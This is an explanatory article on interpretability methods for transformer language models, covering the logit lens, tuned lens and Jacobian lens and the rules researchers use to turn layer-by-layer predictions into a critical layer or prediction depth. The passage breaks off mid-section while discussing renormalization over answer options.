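# Critical layers and prediction depth located with the logit lens and the tuned lens

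## Reading a next-token prediction from a middle layer

A language model computes its prediction of the next word through a fixed series of layers and outputs only the last layer's result. A lens converts the model's internal state after an earlier layer into a probability for every possible next word. Researchers use lenses to identify the layer at which an answer forms, settles or goes wrong. Two measures they report are the critical layer and the prediction depth. The critical layer is where the model's accuracy when the prompt contains correct examples starts to differ from its accuracy when the examples are false. The prediction depth is the first layer from which the top prediction for a single input no longer changes. The simplest lens is the logit lens, which needs no training. The tuned lens adds a learned correction at each layer. Both measures are calculated from the lens's output,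 so a distortion in the lens can change the reported layer even if the model stays the same.

### The residual stream

The models are transformers, which first split their input into tokens, words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for instance, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). Each token gets a vector, a long list of numbers, which the layers change step by step. The largest version of GPT-2, the 2019 model on which the logit lens was first used, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, vectors of 1,600 numbers and 48 layers. Some papers number layers from 0 and others from 1, so a layer number means little without the model's total.

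A layer has two parts, attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, which some papers call a feed-forward network). The attention heads move information between tokens. Each head computes how much weight to give the current position and each earlier one, then adds a transformed mixture of their vectors to the current position. It cannot use later positions. The MLP works on each position separately.

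Neither part replaces the vector it works on. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the transformer as a running sum, the residual stream, from which every head and MLP takes its input and to which it adds its output. At any depth the sum equals the token's original vector plus everything that the layers so far have added. What one layer adds stays there until some later layer cancels it. The hidden state is the value of this sum for one token position after a given layer. Write $h_\ell$ for the hidden state after $\ell$ layers and $F_\ell$ for what the next layer adds:

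$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell)$$

(Through attention, $F_\ell$ also depends on the hidden states of earlier tokens, which the notation leaves out.)

The unembedding follows the last layer. It normalizes the vector to a standard scale, then uses a matrix $W_U$ to convert it into one score, or logit, for each vocabulary token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities; a token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is about 7.4 times as probable. The unembedding runs at every position, so the model predicts the next token after each token of the prompt, not only the last.

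### From the running sum to the logit lens

The logit lens follows from the sum in two steps, which Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, set out. Take a model with $L$ layers and stop after $\ell$ of them. Applying the equation above repeatedly gives the final hidden state as the present one plus all the updates still to come, so the model's output is

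$$\text{logits} = \mathrm{Norm}\Big[\,h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell}^{L-1} F_k(h_k)\Big]\,W_U$$

This is exact, whatever $\ell$ is. The logit lens sets the sum of later updates to zero:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{Norm}[\,h_\ell\,]\,W_U$$

The result is the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing. In a real model those layers do add updates, and nothing in the derivation implies that the updates are small.

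The final normalization matters, though short descriptions of the lens often omit it. In the GPT-2 experiments of *VISIT* (2023), readings without it gave tokens that looked out of place in the text. At the last layer no updates remain, so the formula must reproduce the model's output exactly. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of why instructions to avoid a word backfire, checks for this match on every prompt.

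The idea comes from a blog post on GPT-2, *interpreting GPT* (2020), by the pseudonymous nostalgebraist. The post shows the top prediction at every second layer while the model processes the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. After the fragment "We train GPT-3, an aut", an earlier layer gives "oreceptor" and later ones give "oregressive", which correctly completes "autoregressive". After "model with 175", an earlier layer gives "million" and the final prediction is a comma, although the text continues with "billion". The readings therefore converge on the model's output, whether or not it is correct. Very early layers often give nonsense, the following ones give words of roughly the right kind, and the distribution is often close to its final form well before the last layer. These results led nostalgebraist to the view that the layers refine a guess. Belrose and colleagues share this view, which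 they call iterative inference, and describe each layer as making a small update to a latent prediction.

A middle layer need not yield a readable prediction. nostalgebraist observed that a model could rotate its vectors at every layer and still carry out the same computation, in which case a lens would show gibberish throughout. Two features of transformers make this less likely. Each layer adds to its input, so it can easily leave the vector mostly unchanged, and training usually penalizes large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. These features give reason to expect some readability but don't guarantee it. Training fits the unembedding only to the final hidden state, and *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between scripts, cites this as the reason readings can be poorly calibrated, especially in early layers. Its lens analysis covers only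 the last ten layers.

### One prompt, layer by layer

Many lens experiments use few-shot prompts, which put a few solved examples, called demonstrations, before the question. The model can learn the task from these demonstrations without any change to its weights.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, trace a one-example prompt through GPT2-medium, which has 24 layers, numbered here from 0. The prompt asks for the capital of France, gives the answer "Paris", and then asks for the capital of Poland. At the last position, where the model must predict the answer, the lens shows no change in the relevant words for the first several layers. "Poland" then rises and is the top prediction at layer 18. It is still on top after the attention heads in layer 19 add their output, but "Warsaw" replaces it when the MLP in that layer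 adds its vector. "Warsaw" stays the top prediction through the remaining layers.

The sequence of predictions for one position, layer by layer, is called a trajectory. In tasks on capitals, colours and past tenses, Merullo and colleagues found that the subject of the question rises first in the predictions and the answer then displaces it. This happened in most of the models they tried, the largest of which was BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters. The switch tended to come about two thirds of the way through the layers. Their plots include only prompts that the models answered correctly, so they show little about how a wrong answer forms.

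A lens predicts only one token, so it shows just a fragment of an answer that spans several tokens. If the prompt stops at the end of a sentence, the lens predicts punctuation. Experimenters therefore choose questions with one-token answers or score only the first token of an answer.

### Three questions about a trajectory

Warsaw appears at layer 19, but an answer can also appear and then disappear in later layers, and the layer reported depends heavily on what counts as appearing. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) applies the Jacobian lens to Gemma-3-4B-it, a model with 34 layers, on the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". This lens uses an averaged linear map to carry the hidden state to the final layer before reading it. At the last token, the top word is "Texas" at layer 25, "Dallas" from 26 to 30, and "Austin" from 31 onward. "Austin" is already among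 the top five at layer 26, so a researcher who accepts a place in the top five reports a layer five earlier than one who requires first place.

The top prediction can become final at a later layer than the one where it first appears. *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models* (2025) separately tracks the layer where the top token first matches the correct answer and the layer where it becomes final. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) applies the second criterion to every token that a model generates, taking the earliest layer from which the top prediction stays equal to the final one. This doesn't require a correct answer, because the comparison is with the model's own output.

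Finding the layer where two conditions diverge requires comparing trajectories from both. *Semantic Gravity Wells* tracks the probability of a forbidden word through a model with 28 layers, numbered from 0, and compares runs in which the instruction worked with runs in which it failed. The probability is near zero in both groups up to layer 21, and the groups separate from layer 22. In the successful runs, the probability peaks around layer 25 and then falls, while in the failed runs it keeps rising. Researchers who study false demonstrations similarly compare prompts containing correct examples with prompts containing incorrect ones. Answering each of the three questions with a layer number still requires an exact rule.

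### Readable and used

When the lens reads an answer at some layer, it shows that the hidden state contains that word in a form the unembedding can decode, but not that the model uses the word there. Later layers may not use it or may overwrite it. Lincroft and colleagues caution that later layers may also depend on information that never ranks at the top of the lens's predictions.

Some readings reflect more than the hidden state. Multilingual models that translate from French to Chinese often show English words in their middle layers, which suggests that they pass through English. Northeastern's *Week 1*, a set of university course notes on interpretability, raises another possibility, that an unembedding trained mostly on English text may turn almost any vector into English tokens more readily than into others. Looking at more trajectories would not show which explanation is right.

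To find out whether a model uses the information in a hidden state, an experimenter has to change the state and see what happens to the output. One way is activation patching, which replaces a hidden state in one run with the state from another. Lincroft and colleagues demonstrate it on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with two unfinished sentences that call for the name of a city, one about the Eiffel Tower and the other about the Colosseum. At layer 20 of 80, the logit lens ranks "France" first and "Paris" third at the token "Tower". Replacing the hidden state at the last token of "Colosseum" with this one changes the answer from "Rome" to "Paris". For this pair of prompts, at this layer and position, the state carried something the answer depends on.

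The Warsaw trajectory has partial support of the same sort. Merullo and colleagues took the vector that the MLP had added at layer 19 and inserted it into prompts made of repeated nonsense words and a country's name. With "China" in the prompt, "Beijing" became the top prediction. Across all the countries, the correct capital rose on average from about 10th to about 3rd place, and it came first in 21.3% of cases. The effect is real, since the prompts gave no hint of the task. But the experimenters had to replace the MLP outputs of several layers at once, and chose layers 18 to 23. This suggests that more than one layer contributes to the change, although it appeared at a single layer under the lens.

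Zahedi and colleagues found a sharper mismatch in the Dallas question. "Texas" is readable at the token "Dallas" and again at the last token of the prompt. They edited the hidden state at each place, removing its component along one state's direction and adding a component along another's. At the city's token, at layer 21 of 34, the edit produced the new state's capital in 92% of 40 pairs. At the last token, it did so in at most 8% of pairs at any layer. On the Dallas prompt, swapping in California at the last token made the model answer "California", so the edit affected the output but did not lead to "Sacramento". A map of lens readings would show the same word at both places despite this difference. The evidence comes from one model and from questions it answered correctly, and a failed edit is always weaker evidence than a successful one, but the contrast between 92% and 8% is hard to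 attribute to noise.

An edit that clearly shifts the lens reading may barely change the model's answer. In *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026), patching in the attention output at one layer from a prompt in another language shifted the Jacobian lens reading clearly toward that language, but newly produced the predicted answer in only 1 of 80 pairs. Patching the whole hidden state at the same layer produced it in 29 of the same pairs. The attention patch did raise the predicted answer's score margin, but only about a seventh as much as the full patch did. Judging the attention patch by the lens reading alone would have badly overestimated its effect on the model's output.

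A model can also use a word that the lens does not show. Zahedi and colleagues tested prompts that ask for antonyms or French translations. At layer 4, the Jacobian lens ranked the input word only about 200th at that word's own token, and at layer 12 it could still show formatting tokens there. But when they replaced that token's whole hidden state with the one from a prompt with a different word, the answer changed to match the new word in 80% of antonym pairs and 88% of translation pairs.

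## How the logit lens and the tuned lens differ

The logit lens gives readable trajectories for GPT-2 but fails on several later models. On the 32-layer GPT-Neo-2.7B, Belrose and colleagues got no interpretable predictions before layer 21, even with a variant that nostalgebraist had devised for this model family in 2021. The variant runs the hidden state through the model's last layer before the unembedding. In more than half the layers of BLOOM 560M and OPT 125M, the top prediction was often the token the model had just read.

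Some models use one matrix both to turn tokens into vectors at the start and to score them at the end. In these models, the vector that enters the first layer tends to score highest for its own token, so the logit lens can return the input token. In *Lexical Reference Frames*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that before the first layer, the logit lens returned the input token at most positions in SmolLM3-3B, which shares the matrix, but almost never in OLMo3-7B, which has two separate matrices.

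Belrose and colleagues describe two more general faults, bias and drift. Both can distort a trajectory that looks perfectly sensible.

### Bias

Take a large sample of text and average the probability that the model gives to one token, say the comma, over all positions. Then compute the same average from the lens at some layer. The lens may be wrong at any single position, but if it is unbiased the two averages agree for every token in the vocabulary. Belrose and colleagues measure the disagreement with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. With $p(v)$ for the model's average probability of token $v$ and $q_\ell(v)$ for the lens's average at layer $\ell$, it is

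$$D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q_\ell) = \sum_v p(v)\,\log_2 \frac{p(v)}{q_\ell(v)}$$

The divergence is zero if the averages match, and it is measured in bits because the logarithm is base 2. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, it was about 4 to 5 bits in most layers. A divergence of 4 bits means that, for a typical token to which the model assigns high probability, the lens's average probability is too low by a factor of 16; at 5 bits, the factor is 32. For comparison, Belrose and colleagues found a divergence of 0.0068 bits, a factor of about 1.005, between the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, two models from the same family that differ 75-fold in size.

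GPT-Neo is one of the families on which the logit lens works worst, so 4 to 5 bits is probably not typical. But even with a smaller bias, a researcher cannot safely interpret a trajectory of predictions as a belief that the model revises as it gathers evidence. An observer cannot predict which way a rational agent's beliefs will move, but anyone who knows which tokens the lens underrates at an early layer can predict that their probabilities will rise on average. Such a token will appear to rise at later layers even if nothing in the model has changed its standing.

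### Drift

The unembedding is suited to hidden states in the form the last layer produces, but earlier layers use somewhat different coordinates. Belrose and colleagues measured this difference in Pythia 12B by computing a covariance matrix for each layer, which records how strongly each pair of coordinates varies together across many tokens, and comparing the matrices across layers.

Two coordinates with very high variance appear at layer 4 of 36 and dominate the comparison of covariances between layers. Such outliers are common in transformers and differ from layer to layer. The final normalization divides by the overall size of the vector, so one huge coordinate shrinks all the others. The logit lens may therefore give poor predictions merely because a layer has an outlier that the unembedding isn't fitted to, or lacks one that it is fitted to. With the two outliers removed, the pattern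 is smoother, with covariances less similar the further apart two layers are, and the final layer often differs sharply from those before it.

Neighbouring layers still use nearly the same coordinates. When Belrose and colleagues deleted single layers from the 32-layer Pythia 6.9B, deleting the first made the predictions much worse, but deleting any other barely changed their quality. A layer can evidently work with a hidden state from one step further back. The gap is much larger for the logit lens, which at mid-depth uses the unembedding to decode a state from many layers before the final one.

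### Building the tuned lens

The logit lens replaces the sum of all later updates with zero. If those updates are far from zero on average, this is a poor substitute, because the model may depend on their average as a constant that is always there. The first repair is therefore to replace zero with a learned vector $b_\ell$, one for each layer:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

This vector is the same for every input, so it can correct a constant offset but not a change of coordinates. The second repair is a learned matrix $A_\ell$, which converts the coordinates of layer $\ell$ into those that the unembedding expects. Together they make the tuned lens:

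$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell) = \mathrm{Norm}[\,A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell\,]\,W_U$$

Belrose and colleagues call the pair $(A_\ell, b_\ell)$ the translator of that layer. Its output goes through the model's own normalization and unembedding, which stay fixed, so there are fewer values to learn. For the largest GPT-2, whose vectors have 1,600 numbers, each layer's matrix has about 2.6 million entries, while a new unembedding for that layer would have about 80 million. Belrose and colleagues also tried learning new unembeddings and found that they took considerably more training and often predicted worse.

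Training adjusts only the translators and leaves the model frozen. For each layer it minimizes the average divergence between the model's final distribution and the lens's distribution on the same input $x$:

$$\min_{A_\ell,\, b_\ell}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[ D_{KL}\big(p_{\text{final}}(x)\,\big\|\,p_\ell^{\text{tuned}}(x)\big)\Big]$$

Unlike the bias measure, which compares averages over the whole sample, this loss compares the two distributions at every position.

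The tuned lens trains each translator to match the model's output rather than the word that comes next in the text. In nostalgebraist's GPT-2 example, the model predicts a comma after "model with 175", although the text continues with "billion". Training on the text would reward a translator for finding "billion" in the hidden state, even if the model doesn't use the information that points to it. The translator would then predict the text better but describe the model less accurately. Training on the output rewards the translator for predicting the comma, which removes this incentive to learn more than the model has learned.

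Each translator starts as the identity ($A_\ell = I$, $b_\ell = 0$), so before training the tuned lens is exactly the logit lens. *LatentLens* (2026), a study of how language models represent images, writes the map as $h + Wh + b$ with $W$ starting at zero. In this form, weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, pulls the translator back towards the identity, so it departs from the logit lens only as far as fitting the data requires. Belrose and colleagues trained for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, about 65 million in all, using held-out text from the model's own pretraining data where it was available. Training a full set of translators took under an hour on one machine with eight A40 GPUs.

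The tuned lens had much lower bias than the logit lens, and it had lower perplexity (a measure of how badly a predictor does on the actual next token) at every depth in the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B. Tests of translators on layers they weren't trained for also support the explanation by drift. A translator trained for one layer of Pythia 12B usually did only modestly worse on nearby layers, and the drop was larger where the covariances of the two layers were less alike (rank correlation −0.78). Translators trained on LLaMA 13B did almost as well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it, as translators trained on Vicuna itself.

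The tuned lens needs only a running sum of updates, so it is not limited to transformers. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, trained tuned lenses for two recurrent architectures, Mamba and RWKV, and again found lower perplexity than with the logit lens at every layer. But Mamba uses the same matrix for input and output, and the earliest layers of a small Mamba model decoded to the input token even with the tuned lens. Better agreement with the output does not always make readings more interpretable. *LatentLens* compared both lenses on vectors representing parts of an image, in four combinations of language model and image encoder. The tuned lens raised the share of interpretable readings by 1.8 percentage points in one combination and lowered it in the other three.

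### Whether the lens depends on what the model depends on

A trained decoder can use a pattern in the hidden state that the model ignores. Belrose and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether the tuned lens does this.

"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" searches for the direction in the hidden state whose removal changes the lens's output most, then for the most influential direction at right angles to it, and so on. It removes a direction by setting the hidden state's component along it to its average over the dataset, because setting it to zero could produce states that never occur in practice. It then removes the same directions from the hidden states of the running model, lets the remaining layers finish, and measures how much the final output changes. At layer 18 of 24 in Pythia 410M, a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the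 model have a rank correlation (Spearman's ρ) of 0.89. No direction has a large influence on the lens but little influence on the model.

The reverse case is less reassuring because even the directions that the lens barely used changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits, so the model is somewhat more sensitive than the lens. The search exposes spurious patterns well, but because it starts from the lens, it is poor at finding what the lens misses.

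The other experiment tested whether editing a hidden state changes the lens's output and the model's output in the same way. If an edit makes the lens double the probability of "dog", the model's output should shift towards "dog" as well. At each of the 12 layers of Pythia 160M, Belrose and colleagues took the ten most influential directions and replaced that part of one token's hidden state with the corresponding part from a random other text. They call the resulting change in the lens's distribution the stimulus and the change in the model's distribution the response. They compared the two using a cosine similarity between the changes in log-probability, weighted so that rare tokens count for little.

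Stimulus and response were more similar at later layers, as expected when fewer layers remain between them. They agreed somewhat more for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer. This is modest support from a very small model, and the two lenses were not compared on quite equal terms because each supplied its own ten directions.

Both results are evidence that the tuned lens does not invent its predictions from irrelevant patterns. They don't show whether the model has already computed an answer at the layer where the lens shows it. Suppose that a hidden state contains "Poland" and a sign that the answer should be a capital, and that a later layer will combine them into "Warsaw". A translator can learn to raise the logits of all Polish cities in response to the first and of all capitals in response to the second. Together these increases would make "Warsaw" the top prediction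 before the model has computed it. Removing the "Poland" direction would then disrupt both the lens's prediction and the model's. The lens would pass the causal tests, but the reported layer would still be too early if the researcher wanted the layer at which the model produces the answer.

### A lens built from derivatives

The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026, also applies a matrix to the hidden state before the unembedding, but it does not fit that matrix to the model's predictions. It uses the Jacobian, the table of derivatives that records how much each number in a final-layer hidden state changes when one number in the earlier state changes slightly. As *U-Space* (2026) describes the procedure, a researcher runs unlabelled prompts through the frozen model, computes these derivatives backwards from the last layer, and averages the effect of a hidden state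 on the final states at its own position and at later ones. With $t$ for the position of the hidden state and $t'$ for the same or a later position, the matrix and the readout, which *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) also sets out, are

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{JacobianLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{Norm}[\,J_\ell h_\ell\,]\,W_U$$

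The Jacobian lens's matrix reflects what a hidden state tends to cause, whereas a tuned lens translator reflects anything in the state that helps to predict the output. Because the matrix also includes effects on later positions, the Jacobian lens can surface words that the model is disposed to produce further on, so agreement with the next token is a less natural test for it. Its weakness is that it uses one averaged matrix per layer, which cannot capture how a hidden state's effect depends on the rest of the prompt.

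### Two arguments about an early answer

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) argue for the logit lens in *Overthinking the Truth*, a study of how models process false demonstrations. They compare it with probing, in which a researcher trains a separate classifier to extract an answer from hidden states. They argue that success with a probe is too easy to achieve, because hidden states have thousands of dimensions and a probe can recover a simple distinction from almost any hidden state. If the logit lens finds the answer, the answer lies along a direction that the model itself later decodes from. They place the tuned lens between probing and the logit lens because it has learned parameters but doesn't need a new set for every task.

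One argument against the tuned lens is that its training may erase the signal a researcher is looking for. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) used the logit lens to trace the English words that appear in the middle layers when Llama-2 translates from French to Chinese. They decided against the tuned lens because it is trained to reproduce the model's final output, so it would turn an English-like state into the Chinese answer and "optimize away" the signal. They inferred this from the loss function and did not train a tuned lens to test it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, cites evidence for the concern, crediting Gurnee and colleagues with the finding that the tuned lens skips intermediate steps more than the logit lens does.

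In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) tested where steering, which adds a vector to the hidden state, can push a model towards a chosen answer. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers numbered from 0, a trained probe classified hidden states with more than 93% accuracy at every layer, yet steering at the early layers had no effect. The logit lens found no correct answers up to layer 15 and began to find them between layers 18 and 24, much closer to where steering worked. Across 24 tasks with two possible answers each, the best accuracy of the logit lens also predicted how strongly Billa could steer the model, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. Tasks with near-zero accuracy and near-zero steering effect inflate these correlations. Without those tasks, the correlation falls to about 0.5 in two of the models but stays at 0.84 or above in the other three.

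Billa also compared the two lenses as ways to choose a layer for steering. For each of five types of task in Gemma-2-2B, he found the best layer by trying all 26, then measured how much of that layer's effect he got by steering at the layer where each lens was most accurate.

| Task | Best layer | Logit lens: layer | Share of best effect | Tuned lens: layer | Share of best effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
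| Analogies | 24 | 24 | 100% | 21 | 8% |
| Arithmetic | 23 | 23 | 100% | 25 | −2% |
| Sequences (days, months, letters) | 24 | 24 | 100% | 21 | 47% |
| Opposites, plurals, past tenses | 23 | 24 | 99.7% | 22 | 88% |
| Geography | 22 | 25 | 0.1% | 22 | 100% |

The logit lens does better in four cases out of five. Billa's explanation is that steering works if the added vector points towards the target word in the coordinates of the unembedding, an alignment that the logit lens measures and the tuned lens's translator alters. He considers the tuned lens better for seeing when information first emerges, and it did show answers two to five layers earlier than the logit lens.

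The result fits Halawi and colleagues' argument, but the evidence is weaker than the table suggests. It comes from one small model, and Billa computed the steering vectors for analogies and opposites from only three and four prompts with the target answer, respectively. The last-layer readings also look wrong. Gemma answers 60.1% of the geography prompts correctly, but the logit lens scores only 28% at layer 25, the last layer, where by construction it should match the model. Billa attributes the drop to a different kind of representation in that layer, but a mistake in normalizing or indexing the hidden state seems at least as likely. Two of the misses in the table, one for each lens, are at that layer.

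Gu and colleagues tested more directly whether the logit lens reads along the direction that the model uses. For a given prompt and hidden state, they computed the direction in which a small change to the hidden state, carried through the remaining layers, raises a token's final score fastest. After layer 16 of 32 in OLMo3-7B, the logit lens's direction for the same token was 75 degrees from the computed direction, and the Jacobian lens's was 77 degrees from it. Unrelated directions in such a large space are about 90 degrees apart. Four layers before the output, both lenses were still at least 41 degrees off.

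Much of this gap is unavoidable for any lens, because a lens has one direction per token and layer, while the direction the model responds to changes with the prompt. Gu and colleagues prove that the average cosine between a fixed direction and the model's own cannot exceed a limit set by how much the model's direction varies. At mid-depth in OLMo3-7B the limit is 0.35, or about 70 degrees, so the logit lens is already close to the best a fixed direction can achieve there. The same limit applies to the tuned lens, which Gu and colleagues left out of their measurements because it is trained to match the model's output and they scored readings by closeness to that output.

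The logit lens captures little of a layer's effect, as their second experiment shows. They removed what one layer had added at one position, ran the rest of the model, and recorded the change in the predicted token's score. The correlation between this change and the one the logit lens attributed to the same addition was 0.14 in OLMo3-7B and 0.08 in SmolLM3-3B. The logit lens measures only the direct path, on which a layer's addition stays in the residual stream until the unembedding. Most of the effect passes through later layers, which take the addition as input and compute something new from it.

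Halawi and colleagues are right that an answer visible to the logit lens lies along a direction that the unembedding reads, but the remaining layers respond most strongly to a different direction. The logit lens can also miss an answer that the model already has in another form, so the layers it identifies tend to be late. The tuned lens finds more of these answers, but it cannot distinguish them from answers that are merely predictable from the information used to compute them. The logit lens first shows "Warsaw" at the layer where the word is first in output form, whereas the tuned lens first shows it at the layer where an affine map can predict that the model will say it, which may be before the model has computed the word.

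## Rules that turn a trajectory into one layer number

Researchers use several rules to choose one layer from a trajectory, and on the same trajectory these can give layers at opposite ends of the model. An invented example shows the differences. A model with 12 layers, numbered from 1, chooses between two answers, A and B, and outputs A. The two lenses give A these probabilities, and B has the rest:

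| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | .40 | .42 | .45 | .48 | .55 | .47 | .49 | .58 | .70 | .85 | .92 | .95 |
| Tuned lens | .45 | .52 | .48 | .56 | .62 | .66 | .72 | .79 | .86 | .90 | .93 | .95 |

### Rules for a single prompt

Write $p_\ell(v)$ for the probability that the lens gives token $v$ after layer $\ell$, $\hat v_\ell$ for the token with the highest probability there, and $y = \hat v_L$ for the model's final answer. The first-appearance layer is the first one at which that answer ranks top:

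$$\ell_{\text{first}} = \min\{\ell : \hat v_\ell = y\}$$

With two answers, A ranks top when its probability is above .5. Under the logit lens this first happens at layer 5, but B is back on top at layers 6 and 7. The prediction depth ignores such temporary leads and requires the answer to stay on top through the last layer:

$$\ell_{\text{depth}} = \min\{\ell : \hat v_{\ell'} = y \ \text{ for all } \ell' \ge \ell\}$$

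Under the logit lens it is 8. It is never lower than the first-appearance layer, and the two are equal if the answer stays top-ranked from that layer on.

Prediction depth comes from research on image classifiers. In *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021) used nearest neighbours rather than a lens, classifying an image at each layer by the labels of the 30 training images with the most similar hidden states. An image's prediction depth was the first layer at which this classification matched the network's final one and continued to match it at every later layer. The depth depended on the choice of readout. They also considered a linear classifier, but in one network it could already separate all the training images after the first layer of processing, which would have given those images nearly identical depths.

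Belrose and colleagues brought the measure to language models by replacing the nearest neighbours with a lens. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* calls the measure the settling layer. It numbers layers from 0 and divides by $L-1$, so layer 8 of 12 in the example becomes 7/11, or 0.64. *Looking Beyond The Top-1* (2024) calls it the saturation layer and extends it to the tokens ranked second to fifth. In its worked example, the second, third and fourth tokens each settle one layer after the token ranked above them.

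A rank threshold relaxes the demand for first place. With $r_\ell(y)$ for the answer's rank at layer $\ell$, the first and last crossings of threshold $k$ are

$$\ell_{k}^{\text{first}} = \min\{\ell : r_\ell(y) \le k\}, \qquad \ell_{k}^{\text{last}} = \min\{\ell : r_{\ell'}(y) \le k \ \text{ for all } \ell' \ge \ell\}$$

At $k=1$, the first crossing is the first-appearance layer and the last crossing is the prediction depth. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, mainly use the first crossing because they want to measure the minimum computation a token requires, and they report that the last crossing gives a similar pattern. The choice of $k$ can matter more. Changing it moved the layer for "Austin" by five on the Dallas prompt. In a 12-layer example from *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the expected token may enter the top 20 at layer 6 but not rank first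 until layer 12.

Two other rules use the size of the probability. The largest jump is the layer at which the answer gains most over the layer before:

$$\ell_{\text{jump}} = \underset{\ell \ge 2}{\mathrm{argmax}}\ \big[\,p_\ell(y) - p_{\ell-1}(y)\,\big]$$

The exit layer is the first at which the lens's confidence, the probability of its top token, reaches a threshold $\tau$:

$$\ell_{\text{exit}} = \min\{\ell : \max_v p_\ell(v) \ge \tau\}$$

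Only the exit rule can work while the model is still running, since the others compare each layer with the final answer. But the top token at the exit layer may not be the final answer. In the example, with a threshold of 0.6, the rule exits at layer 1 under the logit lens with answer B, which has probability 0.60 there, and at layer 5 under the tuned lens with answer A.

### Four rules and two lenses

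Applied to the example, with an exit threshold of 0.9, the rules give eight results:

| Rule | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| First-appearance layer | 5 | 2 |
| Prediction depth | 8 | 4 |
| Largest jump | 10 | 4 |
| Exit layer at 0.9 | 11 | 10 |

The choice of rule changes the result by up to six layers with the logit lens and up to eight with the tuned lens. Switching lenses changes it by three, four, six and one layers for the four rules respectively, so no constant correction converts one lens's layers into the other's. The exit layer changes least because a high threshold selects layers near the end, where both lenses approach the same output.

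Comparing layer numbers from different papers is risky because the papers may use different rules. Suppose one paper reports a prediction depth of 8 from the logit lens and another reports an exit layer of 10 from the tuned lens, both for the same model and prompt. A reader who sees only the two numbers might wrongly conclude that the second paper's model settles later. With either rule applied to both lenses, the tuned lens gives the earlier layer.

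The largest jump is the most fragile of the four rules. Under the tuned lens, the probability of A rises by .08 at layer 4 and by .07 at each of layers 2, 8 and 9. If the probability at layer 8 were .81 instead of .79, the largest jump would move from layer 4 to layer 8. The largest jump also depends on the scale. With two answers, the difference between their logits is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and on this scale the largest jump under the tuned lens is at layer 9. The logit difference rises by 0.49 there, compared with 0.32 at layer 4, but the same rise in logit difference produces a smaller rise in probability when the probability is already high. Under the logit lens, the largest jump is at layer 10 on both scales.

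None of these rules shows whether the rest of the distribution has settled. At layer 8, where the top prediction becomes final under the logit lens, the distribution over A and B still diverges from the final one by 0.52 bits. Requiring a divergence below 0.1 bits gives layer 10 instead. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) found a similar difference in language models trained on proteins, where agreement with the final top prediction was often fairly high in early layers, but most of the fall in divergence came towards the end.

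### The half-gap rule for two groups of prompts

For the critical layer, Halawi and colleagues compare accuracy with correct demonstrations and accuracy with permuted labels, false demonstrations that consistently give each class the label of another class. Let $a_\ell^{\text{correct}}$ and $a_\ell^{\text{false}}$ be the accuracies at layer $\ell$. The critical layer is the first at which the gap between them reaches half its final value:

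$$g_\ell = a_\ell^{\text{correct}} - a_\ell^{\text{false}}, \qquad \ell_{\text{crit}} = \min\{\ell : g_\ell \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\, g_L\}$$

GPT-J's average gap at the last layer is about 28 percentage points, so the threshold for that average is 14. Dividing by the final gap makes datasets with large and small effects comparable, but also makes the result depend on the last layer. For example, an eight-layer model with gaps of 0, 0, 2, 5, 10, 14, 20 and 28 points has a critical layer of 6. If the last gap were 42 points and the other gaps stayed the same, the threshold would be 21 and the critical layer would be 8.

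The rule also marks the midpoint of the separation, not its start. In the same example, the gap is already 10 points at layer 5. A researcher who wants the start could lower the fraction from a half to a tenth, but sampling error then becomes a problem. With 1,000 prompts per group, the number Halawi and colleagues use for each dataset, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and the gap between two independent groups has a standard error of about 2.2 points. A threshold of 14 points is well above this, but a gap of 3 points could easily occur by chance at some early layer.

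### All tokens or only the answer options

The example gives A and B all the probability, whereas a real lens spreads it over the whole vocabulary. At a middle layer, "the" might have a probability of .30, A .02 and B .01. Over the whole vocabulary, A is far from first place. Many experimenters discard the other tokens and rescale, which for a set of options $O$ gives

$$p_\ell^{O}(a) = \frac{p_\ell(a)}{\sum_{b \in O} p_\ell(b)}$$

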